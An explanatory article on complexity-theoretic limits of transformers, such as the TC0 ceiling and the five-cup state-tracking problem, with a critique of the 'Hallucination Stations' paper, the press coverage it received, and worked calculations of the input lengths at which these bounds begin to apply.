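# Impossibility theorems and the practical limits of AI: how the results are misread and what they imply

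## The theorems and the terms they use

An impossibility result in computer science is a proof that no system of a stated kind can solve a stated problem under stated assumptions. The best-known example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. Since about 2020, researchers have proved results of the same form about the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, and people often cite these results as limits on what real AI systems can do. Some of these citations are sound, but others omit a condition the proof depends on, such as that inputs grow without bound or that the network must answer with no intermediate work.

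### From a prompt to one token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers (a vector), adds information about the token's position, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention scores every position against the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and replaces each vector with a weighted average of what the other positions hold. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

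A forward pass is one run of the input through all of the network's layers, and it yields one token. To produce longer text, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again, stopping when the network produces an end marker. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a 2024 survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, describes this process. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model produces in this way and takes back in as input before it answers. It adds more forward passes, and the theorems in this section do not cover it.

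The hardware processes all positions within a layer at the same time, but it must run the layers in order because each one needs the previous layer's output. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. For a single pass, the number of layers fixes this depth, so a prompt ten times as long adds parallel work but no layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the theoretical bounds on a single pass to this fixed serial depth.

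A fixed serial depth can still be large. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a formal measure of the serial depth between one readable token and the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies it to Gemma 4 26B A4B, one of Google's Gemma models, and calculates an upper bound of 21,235 at a sequence length of 256k. This is much larger than the number of layers because each layer is a long series of elementary operations.

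### How to read a bound

An asymptotic bound describes how the resources needed grow as the input length $n$ goes to infinity, ignoring constant factors. "Depth $O(\log n)$" means that for some constant $c$, the depth is at most $c \log n$ once $n$ is large enough. The notation doesn't specify $c$, which could be 2 or two million. The main theorem below comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which warns that its negative results apply only to large enough inputs and that transformers may easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small. Finding the input length at which a bound starts to matter takes a separate calculation.

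The words "upper" and "lower" can also confuse readers. An upper bound on a class of models is a set of problems that contains everything the models can compute. A lower bound on the models shows that they can do at least a certain amount, usually by means of weights that someone worked out by hand. For bounds on a *problem*, the lower bound is the negative result and the upper bound the positive one, because a lower bound on a problem is the least time, memory or other resource that any solver must use. Strobl and colleagues sort the transformer literature by bounds on the models, so the impossibility results in their paper are upper bounds.

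In most of these proofs, a network "solves" a problem if it gives the right answer on every input of every length. Proving that it doesn't solve the problem therefore only requires showing that it fails in the worst case, meaning on the hardest input of a given length. Such a proof doesn't show how well the network does on typical inputs.

Many results are also conditional, meaning they are proved only on the assumption that some conjecture is true. Most often, the conjecture is that two classes of problems that seem different really are different. An unconditional result is proved without assuming a conjecture.

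Nearly all the theorems concern expressivity, which is what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Learnability is whether training on realistic data finds weights that compute the function. A proof that no such weights exist also rules out learning the function, but a proof that they exist doesn't show that training will find them. For example, theorists have written down transformer weights that recognise parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), yet the small transformers trained on parity in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) could not fit even their training data. Two more practical terms are length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than those seen in training, and reliability, which is how often a trained system gives the right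 answer on the inputs it receives.

### Classes of problems, from shallow to impossible

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. For transformers, the natural way to measure those resources is with circuits. A circuit is a fixed, loop-free arrangement of logic gates that computes an output from input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the same as serial depth. Each circuit handles only one input length, so a solution to a problem is a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$.

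**TC0** is the set of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes. Polynomial size means at most about $n^k$ gates for an input of $n$ bits, where $k$ is fixed. A simple example is deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are ones, which a single majority gate can compute. TC0 also contains harder problems, such as sorting and the multiplication and division of long integers.

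**NC1** allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, using gates with two inputs. A standard example is working out whether a formula of any size, such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)", is true. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

**P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, such as solving a system of linear equations.

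**NP-hard** problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. No one knows a fast method that works for every formula.

No algorithm can solve an **undecidable** problem, however long it runs. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program stops on a given input. If a program H could do this for every program and input, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D loops forever; if H answers "loops", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Proofs of this kind, called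 diagonal arguments, use any candidate solver's own description to construct an input on which it fails.

The gaps between these classes are much less certain than their names suggest. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that no one has proved, without relying on a conjecture, that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. So any argument from a TC0 bound that transformers cannot do some ordinary computational task depends on an unproved conjecture, even if the headline omits it.

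Many of these papers use the technical term "uniform". A family of circuits could contain an unrelated circuit for each input length, with the answers wired in. Such a family can settle even an undecidable question about "program number $n$", but no one could build it. A uniform family must come from one simple program that prints the circuit for any given length, which rules out families like this.

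### Five cups

State tracking means keeping an exact record of a situation through a sequence of changes. For example, suppose five cups each cover a ball of a different colour, and the cups are swapped two at a time. Finding the red ball after a long series of swaps requires state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal describe the problem as a text that begins "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5", and also as five people who trade coins.

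If the red ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 3 and then positions 3 and 5 moves it to position 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3. Counting how often each swap occurred is therefore not enough to determine where the ball ends up.

Five balls have $5! = 120$ possible arrangements. Each swap $g_i$ is a rearrangement, and the final state after $m$ swaps is the composition

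$$g_m \circ g_{m-1} \circ \cdots \circ g_1 .$$

Mathematicians call this the word problem for $S_5$, the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Someone watching the cups needs very little memory but takes $m$ steps, each of which depends on the one before.

Many helpers working at once can do this faster. One helper combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another combines swaps 3 and 4, and so on. In each later round, they combine the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Each combination is one lookup in a fixed 120-by-120 table. The combinations form a balanced tree, which puts the problem in NC1. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same argument for five lines that cross and recross in an image, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026)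 proves that tracking five or more shuffled objects across video frames is exactly as hard.

A scheme with a constant number of rounds and majority gates could solve the five-object problem only if TC0 equals NC1. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is NC1-complete, which means that it lies in NC1 and that very simple circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. A constant-depth solution to this problem would therefore give constant-depth solutions to every problem in NC1.

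The number of cups matters because with four or fewer, the group of rearrangements can be divided into layers within which the order of moves makes no difference. Counting is then enough, and majority gates can count at constant depth. The group for five cups cannot be divided this way. Tracking a light switch is even simpler, because whether it is on after $n$ flips depends only on whether $n$ is odd, and that question is in TC0. So the popular version of the result, that language models cannot track state, is too broad even within the theory. The difficulty also depends on how the input is written. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that following a chess game is NC1-complete when each move is given only as a source square and a target square, and they note that standard chess notation may make it easier.

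Tracking the order of five objects as they are rearranged has become the standard example in research on state tracking because every other state-tracking problem in the same family can be converted into it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains.

### The TC0 ceiling on transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem concerns a transformer with $d$ layers that works on inputs of length $n$ with $c \log n$ bits of precision. They prove that a uniform family of threshold circuits (circuits of the TC0 kind) can simulate it at depth

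$$3 + (9 + 2d_{\oplus})\,d ,$$

where $d_{\oplus}$ is the constant depth of a circuit that adds up $n$ numbers. The length $n$ does not occur in the formula. Every problem that such a transformer solves is therefore in TC0.

The proof assumes three things:

- The number of layers stays the same as the input grows.
- Every number inside the network has $O(\log n)$ bits, and the operations inside a layer need no more working memory than that. Twenty bits are enough to number the positions in a prompt of a million tokens, but far too few to pack the whole prompt into one value.
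- The network answers in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a model which conditions on its own earlier output falls outside their setup.

The proof builds most of the circuit from lookup tables. Any operation on only $c \log n$ bits has $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a table with $n^c$ rows covers all of them, and a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can hold the table. Such tables handle nearly everything in a layer, including the attention scores (depth 3), the weighting of each vector by its score (3) and the feed-forward step (3). The sums in attention run over all $n$ positions, so they have too many possible inputs for a table. For these the circuit uses majority gates, which can add $n$ numbers at a constant depth $d_{\oplus}$. Each layer contains two such sums, one to normalise the scores and one to average the vectors. The depth is therefore $9 + 2d_{\oplus}$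 per layer, plus 3 at the start for looking up the tokens, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

The ceiling depends less on the precision assumption than on the fixed number of layers and the single pass. Chips use a fixed number of bits, which is stricter than $\log n$, so the ceiling covers them. Fixed precision in fact lowers the ceiling further, since Altabaa and colleagues cite a result that it confines these transformers to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the ceiling also holds when the precision grows polynomially in $n$.

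The proof that these transformers stay within TC0 doesn't depend on any conjecture, but most conclusions about which tasks they cannot do depend on one. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of the kind described can track five cups through every possible series of swaps or evaluate every Boolean formula. If TC0 differs from P, none can solve all systems of linear equations. If TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, none can solve every satisfiability problem. If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still hold, but the conclusion about the cups would no longer follow. Few complexity theorists expect such a proof. One problem that needs no conjecture is computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside the uniform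 version of TC0 that Chiang uses.

People also misread the ceiling in the opposite direction, by taking it to rule out problems below it. The theorem puts problems above the ceiling out of reach, but it doesn't settle which problems below it transformers can solve. Yuan and colleagues make this mistake. They place fixed-depth transformers within TC0 or below, then write that such transformers cannot compute multi-digit addition. Addition is inside TC0 and doesn't even need majority gates. Transformers do have trouble with long sums, but the cause must be something else, such as training.

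Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general trade-off behind their result, though they call the idea speculative. Transformers are practical to train at great scale because the hardware can process all positions in parallel, and any design that allows so much parallelism may be shallow in this sense. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal later added some support by proving the same TC0 ceiling for S4 and Mamba, which belong to a rival family called state-space models. A plain recurrent network can track the five cups with one layer, but it is slow to train because it updates its memory token by token.

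### One network for all lengths

The order of the quantifiers "there is" and "for every" decides what the cups result means in practice. Write $N$ for a network of the kind described, $x$ for an input and $f(x)$ for the right answer. If TC0 differs from NC1, then

$$\text{there is no } N \text{ such that for every } n \text{ and every } x \text{ of length } n:\; N(x) = f(x).$$

For every length $n$ there is a network $N_n$ that is right on every input of length $n$, even though no single network is right at every length. That limit is easily misread as the much stronger, false claim that for some $n$ no network gets all inputs right. The crude reason $N_n$ always exists, given by Altabaa and colleagues, is that a large enough model can memorise the answers for any finite length. The balanced tree suggests a better reason, since a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps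 is enough.

If the theorem rules out a fixed network for a task, that network must fail at infinitely many input lengths, because a lookup table could correct a finite list of errors without leaving TC0. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which the network first fails, and it allows a deeper network to succeed at that length.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested for this pattern in experiments. They trained several kinds of network on a close relative of the cups problem that uses only 60 of the 120 rearrangements, and recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90 percent accuracy at each sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, while the recurrent network needed only one layer at every length. We would expect this from the theorem, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transformers also needed more layers on a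 comparison problem that *is* in TC0. Either transformers cannot express a solution to that problem for a different reason, or training failed to find one that exists. The growth in depth alone therefore doesn't show whether a network is limited by what it can express or by what it can learn.

Strobl and colleagues give two reasons for studying unbounded lengths even though every real prompt is finite. With a maximum length, every problem becomes a finite table and the distinctions between classes collapse. The maximum also keeps rising in practice. These are fair reasons to use the method, but they don't make a statement about all lengths apply to any particular length.

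### The kinds of result

Circuit bounds are one of several families. Another family, communication bounds, counts the information that must pass between parts of the input, regardless of how much computing each position does. In a transformer, that information passes through attention, and the width of the vectors limits how much can get through. Altabaa and colleagues describe one such model, called BAPO, which cuts the prompt at an arbitrary point and gives the later part only a short summary of the earlier part plus a few selected tokens. Majority is hard in this model because a running count has to cross the cut and needs more bits as the input grows. However, BAPO has no proven link to actual transformers, and the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on majority stayed accurate on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training. Other communication bounds do have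 a proven link, so it helps to check which kind a claim relies on.

NP-hardness and undecidability apply to a chess engine or a spreadsheet as much as to a neural network such as a language model.

| Kind of result | What it speaks about | Example | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit bound | One pass through a network with a fixed number of layers, as inputs grow | Tracking five cups through any number of swaps | TC0 differs from NC1 |
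| Communication bound | The information that can pass between parts of the input, whatever each part computes | Majority, when only a summary of fixed size may cross a cut | None in this example |
| NP-hardness | Any fast algorithm on any ordinary computer that must be right on all inputs | Satisfiability of logical formulas | P differs from NP |
| Undecidability and diagonal arguments | Any program, with unlimited time and memory, that must be right on all inputs | The halting problem | None |

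## Finding what a paper proves behind its headline

In January 2026, *Wired* reported on a short mathematical paper as bad news for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no human help. Other outlets repeated the story under stronger headlines. The central claim of the paper, *Hallucination Stations* (2025) by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, is that language models cannot carry out or check tasks "beyond a certain complexity". It is a good first case because the argument is brief and a reader can test nearly every step with the ideas of the previous section and some arithmetic.

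### Theorem 1

Sikka and Sikka estimate that attention takes $O(N^2 d + N d^2)$ operations for a prompt of $N$ tokens, each held as a vector of $d$ numbers. They drop the second term because they expect prompts to be generally long compared with $d$, and treat $N^2 d$ as roughly the number of arithmetic operations the model performs, whatever the prompt asks for. Their intuition is that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this.

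Theorem 1 states the intuition as a general claim. If a prompt of length $N$ contains a computational task "of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher", where $n < N$, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole prompt, and $n$ is the size of the task inside it, such as the number of items in a list or the side length of a matrix.

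That is the wording of the third version, which Sikka and Sikka posted on 15 July 2025, five days after the first. *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs*, a critical essay from the conference organiser Web Directions, quotes the theorem with $O(N^3)$ in place of $O(n^3)$ and $d < N$ in place of $n < N$. In that wording, $d < N$ guarantees that $N^3$ is larger than $N^2 d$, so the comparison is at least internally consistent. In the 15 July version, $n$ can be much smaller than $N$, so $n^3$ can be far below $N^2 d$ however long the prompt is.

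Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" in an unusual sense. They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model carried out the task incorrectly and reached the answer by accident. So even if the theorem held, it would not imply that the model's answer is wrong.

### The gap in the proof

The proof rests on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. They showed that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another as inputs get longer, there is a yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. Their proof is a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem, but with a limit on running time. It constructs a problem about what programs answer when given their own text, so that every program that keeps to the smaller limit gets some input wrong.

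The hierarchy theorem establishes that *some* problems need more than $O(N^2 d)$ time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that models will fail at any task that requires more than this, "such as the ones in our examples above". The first part is true almost by definition, since nobody can finish a job in fewer steps than it requires. The second part needs a proof that the tasks in the examples require that many steps. The hierarchy theorem doesn't provide one, because it doesn't show how much time specific tasks such as matrix multiplication, travel booking or tax returns need.

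The notation makes the gap easy to miss, because $O(n^3)$ is only an upper bound. Adding two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n$ steps, so it is also $O(n^3)$, and Theorem 1, read literally, implies that a model must hallucinate whenever someone asks it for a sum. The argument needs a lower bound, written $\Omega(n^3)$, that holds for *every* method of doing the task. Such bounds are very hard to prove, and for most everyday tasks nobody has one.

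The paper's second example, matrix multiplication, shows that a method of solving a problem can take many more steps than the problem requires. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and others have since improved on it. No one has proved that the problem needs substantially more than $n^2$ steps.

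The first example contains a more obvious slip of the same type. The task is to list every string of length $k$ that can be made from $n$ tokens, and there are $n^k$ of them. Sikka and Sikka say the same limit applies to any variant of the task, including counting the strings. But the count is $n^k$, which we can calculate without listing any strings. For two tokens and length ten, it is 1,024.

The corollary about checking has the same weakness. Sikka and Sikka argue that if a task takes $n^3$ steps or more, verifying the result generally takes at least as many, so one agent cannot check another's work. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found how to check a claimed product $C$ of two matrices $A$ and $B$ in about $n^2$ steps. The checker picks a random vector $x$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ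 at least half the time, so after twenty rounds the chance of missing the error is below one in a million. Some other checks may well be hard, including the paper's example of confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest possible, but that has to be shown for each task.

The hierarchy theorem does support a weaker claim. For any model with a fixed limit on computation per answer, there is a problem that a computer with a somewhat larger limit can solve but that the model gets wrong on some input. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture, and it applies equally to every program that runs under a time limit.

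### One token or a whole answer

Even with a proper lower bound, the theorem would wrongly compare the computation needed for the whole task with the computation used to generate a single token. $N^2 d$ estimates the computation in one forward pass, which yields one token, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes. Sikka and Sikka describe this process correctly when they explain how a model generates text, but their theorem doesn't account for it.

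A commenter in the *Hallucination Stations* thread on the programmers' forum Lobsters compared this to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The commenter added that a language model can solve any decidable problem if it makes enough predictions. That second claim is too strong for a model with a maximum prompt length, but the objection to the proof is sound.

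Listing all strings shows the problem best because its lower bound is secure. Writing out $n^k$ strings takes at least $n^k$ steps. But the model also has to write them out, and it makes another pass for each token it writes. The 1,024 strings of length ten contain 10,240 tokens, so the model has at least 10,240 passes to produce them. For large $k$, the list is too long for the model or any other computer to finish.

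### The numbers for a 17-token prompt

Sikka and Sikka report one measurement, in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, always ran 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt on their system, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle. This is evidence for their claim that the budget is fixed, but it also shows that the budget is very large. A task of size 17 that takes $n^3$ operations needs $17^3 = 4{,}913$, so a single pass performs about 22 million times as many as the task requires.

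The measurement also disagrees with the formula. For $N^2 d$ to equal the measured count at $N = 17$, $d$ would have to be about 378 million, but the vectors in a model of this size hold a few thousand numbers. The term that Sikka and Sikka dropped accounts for the missing operations. The "3B" in the model's name stands for about three billion weights, and for each token the model uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition. That gives roughly 6 billion operations per token, close to the 6.4 billion obtained by dividing the measured total by 17.

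We can now ask when a cubic task would exceed the budget of one pass. Let $n$ be as large as the prompt allows, which is the most favourable case for the theorem, and count only the 6.4 billion operations per token. The two sides are equal when

$$n^3 = 6.4 \times 10^9 \, n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \sqrt{6.4 \times 10^9} \approx 80{,}000 .$$

| Task size $n$ | Operations in a task that takes $n^3$ | Operations in one pass over $n$ tokens, without the quadratic term |
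|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4,913 | 109 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 6.4 trillion |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 64 trillion |
| 80,000 | 512 trillion | 514 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million trillion | 6,400 trillion |

The true crossing point is higher because the quadratic part of attention adds a lot of work on long prompts. Each layer spends about $4d$ operations on every pair of positions it compares. A model of this size might plausibly have 30 layers and vectors of 3,000 numbers, which would add about $360{,}000\,n^2$ operations and move the crossing point to nearly 380,000 tokens. If the software skips the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one, the crossing point is about 210,000 tokens. Some current models accept prompts that long, but a request to book a flight is far shorter, and the calculation still counts only the work for a single token of the answer.

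Matrix multiplication never reaches the threshold. Two $n \times n$ matrices have $2n^2$ entries, so if each entry takes at least one token, $N$ is at least $2n^2$. The budget in the paper's formula is then at least $4n^4 d$, which exceeds the $n^3$ operations of standard matrix multiplication at every size. Sikka and Sikka say the model fails when the matrices' sides exceed its vocabulary size, but vocabulary size doesn't appear in their operation count. Vocabularies commonly have about 100,000 tokens, and a matrix with sides that long has ten billion entries, ten thousand times as many as fit in a million-token prompt.

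None of this arithmetic shows that a model can multiply large matrices. A model performs the same multiplications and additions on every prompt of a given length, and they help with a task only if training has arranged them into a method that solves it. Tracking the five cups through a thousand swaps takes only about a thousand table lookups, while one pass over a thousand tokens performs more than six trillion operations. Yet if TC0 differs from NC1, the TC0 bound rules out any fixed-depth solution that works for every number of swaps. A single entry of a matrix product, by contrast, is a sum of products, which is in TC0 even though the schoolbook method for the whole matrix takes a cubic number of operations. The number of operations can therefore make a task look easier or harder than it is for a single pass, so a theory of what one pass can do has to account for depth, as the circuit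 bounds do.

### The exceptions the authors make

In the paper's closing discussion, Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual models and write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". In support, they cite the view of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, that intelligence can emerge from parts that are not intelligent themselves.

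This caveat is fair but hard to reconcile with the theorem. Suppose two copies of one model take turns, each reading what the other wrote. If the pair can do more than one copy can in a single pass, then so can one copy that reads its own earlier output, because the computation is the same. Theorem 1 also explicitly includes agents, which normally call a model many times per task.

The paper also considers reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It leaves a more rigorous analysis for later and tentatively gives two reasons for doubting that such models escape the limit. One is that each token still comes from the same basic operation, and a step in the reasoning may need more computation than that operation provides. This would be decisive only if the step could not be split into smaller ones, and computer programs routinely split large calculations into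 small steps.

Their other, better reason is that a model can spend only a limited number of tokens on reasoning, and some tasks need far more steps than the limit allows. They point to tests by researchers at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs. Moving $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575, and a model that has to write out each one will reach its token limit before it finishes. This limit does constrain written answers, but it differs between models and changes from year to year, and the constraint doesn't follow from Theorem 1.

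### From the paper to the headlines

Futurism's headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, omits the paper's qualification "beyond a certain complexity". The article restores the phrase but adds that this level of complexity is "pretty low". The theorem doesn't support that claim, and the paper's own operation count contradicts it. Futurism also mentions that the paper has not been peer reviewed, a useful detail that many reports of this kind omit.

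Dir.bg's *Учени: AI агентите не могат да бъдат напълно надеждни* ("Scientists: AI agents cannot be fully reliable"), a Bulgarian retelling that closely follows the same points, changed the remark further. It attributes the opinion that the level is "surprisingly low" to the Sikkas themselves, and so presents the journalist's aside as a finding. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Un nou studiu susține că inteligența artificială ...*, whose headline describes today's AI as running into a mathematical wall, relayed a report by the technology site Gizmodo. It was careful to write that the study "claims" to offer a proof, but it too described a ceiling much lower than AI companies are willing to admit.

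Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, told Wired that "there is no way" language models "can be reliable", according to Futurism, and agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. But he also said that the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" and that developers can build components around the model that "overcome those limitations". This is a large concession, since most agents in use are a model with components around it, such as a program that runs the code the model writes. Futurism put the concession at the end of its article, and Dir.bg reported "overcome" as "partly compensate".

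*The ceiling problem*, a Financial Express newspaper column, moves in the opposite direction from Sikka's concession and describes a structural ceiling that engineering can raise but not remove. It says a transformer performs a finite amount of computation "for each response", which repeats the paper's confusion between a token and an answer in a form few readers would notice. The column adds that a model cannot recognise when it has reached its limit. Models do often give wrong answers confidently, but the time hierarchy theorem has no bearing on whether a system can notice that a task is too big for it.

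The industry's replies mostly accepted the premise. Futurism summarises them as a claim that guardrails outside the model can filter out enough errors for companies to trust agents with real work. Tudor Achim, a co-founder of Harmonic, which builds AI for formally checked mathematics, called hallucinations intrinsic to language models and "also necessary for going beyond human intelligence", according to Web Directions. Neither reply disputes the theorem, so a reader who saw only this exchange would reasonably conclude that the mathematics was settled and only the remedy was in question.

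Futurism also cites OpenAI research as support, because OpenAI's scientists concede that accuracy will never reach 100 percent. That paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, concerns a different cause of error. In one of its examples, a model gives three different wrong dates for a person's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knows the date. Recalling a birthday takes hardly any computation, so a shortage of operations cannot explain the mistake. The paper analyses such errors with the theory of learning from examples. As Futurism itself reports, the paper rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

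### Questions to put to a proof

Web Directions suggests four good questions to ask about such a paper: what the authors modelled, what assumptions the proof requires, whether real systems satisfy them, and whether the authors disclaim the strong reading. But the essay advises against asking whether the proof is correct, on the grounds that it almost certainly is, and it calls the Sikkas' theorem true. That is too generous for a paper that has not been through review. The following list keeps the question of whether the proof is correct and breaks it into parts a non-specialist can check.

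1. What exactly is the theorem? Copy it from the latest version of the paper and write down what each letter counts. If there are two letters for size, find out how they are related.
2. Does the proof cover the task in the headline, or does it only show that some hard task exists? The words to look for are "there is" and "for every".
3. Where does the difficulty of the task come from? A proved lower bound is strong evidence and a widely believed conjecture is good evidence. The running time of one familiar method is neither.
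4. What does the limit apply to? It could be one pass, one complete answer, or a long session in which the system uses other software.
5. At what size does the limit take effect? Put in the figures for an actual model and compare the result with the inputs people give it.
6. Does the proof require the right answer on every input? If so, it may have little bearing on a system that people judge by its usual performance.
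7. How do the authors define the words that reach the headline, such as "hallucinate" or "reason"?
8. Would the same argument apply to a laptop, or to a person with pencil and paper? If it would, it cannot explain why AI in particular should fail.
9. Which systems do the authors exclude? The answer is often in the discussion section or an interview. Web Directions gives the case of Hector Zenil, who proved that models degrade when they train on their own output and the share of fresh outside data shrinks to zero. A blog post presented this as proof that AI cannot improve itself, although Zenil had written that his results don't cover all forms of self-improvement.
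10. Has anyone looked for the predicted failure? Sikka and Sikka measured how many operations a model performs, but they did not test whether its answers get worse once a task passes their threshold.

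## Working out at what input length a bound takes effect

A theorem about inputs that grow without bound applies to a particular model only from some input length onwards, and we can often calculate that length. The proof contains an inequality between the size of the input and the size of the network. If we put in the sizes of a real model and solve for the input, we get the shortest length at which the theorem rules anything out.

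The examples below use Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta. It has 32 layers, each with $H = 32$ attention heads, which run the attention step in parallel with separate weights. Each head produces vectors of $d = 128$ numbers, usually stored in $p = 16$ bits each. The product $Hdp$ is 65,536, or $2^{16}$. It appears in several theorems because it is roughly the number of bits one position can receive from another part of the prompt in a single layer.

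### Two lists of facts and one layer

Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother, then lists everyone's profession, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Answering means composing two functions: $g$ takes a person to their mother, and $f$ takes the mother to her profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that if each list has $n$ entries, a single transformer layer must get some of these questions wrong whenever

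$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n .$$

The proof involves three people. Faye knows the list $f$, Grace knows the list $g$, and Xavier knows the person $x$ and has to work out $f(g(x))$. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Faye doesn't know which entry Xavier needs, because she doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message has to describe her whole list. There are $n^n$ possible lists, and telling them apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If she sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them when the question is about an entry where they differ.

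The tokens that describe $f$ correspond to Faye. At the question's token, each head computes a weighted average, which is one sum over all tokens divided by another. The tokens for $f$ contribute a vector of $d$ numbers to the numerator and a single number to the denominator. With $p$ bits per number and $H$ heads, their total contribution is $H(d+1)p$ bits.

Before putting in numbers, we have to settle what $d$ is. The theorem calls it the "embedding dimension", which normally means the length of the whole vector at a position, 4,096 in this model. But the paper's definitions write that as a capital $D$ and use the small $d$ for the output of one head, and the count of bits in the proof works only with the per-head number. The choice changes the answer a great deal:

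- With $d = 128$, the left side is $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$, and the bound takes effect at about 5,300 entries per list.
- With $d = 4{,}096$, the left side is 2,097,664, and the bound would take effect at about 124,000 entries.

So the correct figure is about 5,300. Two lists of that length make more than 10,000 sentences, or around 85,000 tokens at eight tokens a sentence. Many current models accept a prompt that long. Peng and colleagues write that their results apply once the lists are longer than the dimension parameters, which are typically in the hundreds. The threshold is indeed in the hundreds for a layer with one head, at 258 entries, but it rises to thousands with 32 heads.

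Smaller choices also change the figure. The numbers in Faye's message are partial sums, and software often keeps such sums at 32 bits even when the rest of the model uses 16. That raises the threshold to about 9,900. If the second list names countries, of which there are about 200, each entry carries at most 7.6 bits, and at 16-bit precision the threshold is about 8,600. For one layer, then, a fair answer is between five and ten thousand entries. If the precision is unlimited, the inequality never holds and the theorem gives no bound, but *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves one for one-layer transformers in that case, using a different technique.

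### How often the layer must fail

Passing the threshold doesn't mean that the layer fails on every question. If $R = n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p$ is the number of missing bits, Peng and colleagues guarantee an error rate of at least

$$\frac{R}{3n\log_2 n} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{H(d+1)p}{n \log_2 n}\right),$$

averaged over random lists and random questions. Just above the threshold this is almost zero. For our layer it is 4 percent at 6,000 entries, 17 percent at 10,000 and 32 percent at 100,000, and it never reaches one third however long the lists become.

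The ceiling of one third comes from the method of proof. Peng and colleagues show that the guarantee is within a factor of about three of the best possible for the three people in the story, because Faye can use her bits to send as many entries as fit. At 10,000 entries she can send nearly half her list, so Xavier is wrong at most about half the time. A real layer may do far worse than Faye, since sums of weighted vectors are a poor way to encode a list. A single layer is therefore certain to have started making errors by 5,300 entries, and it could well start much earlier.

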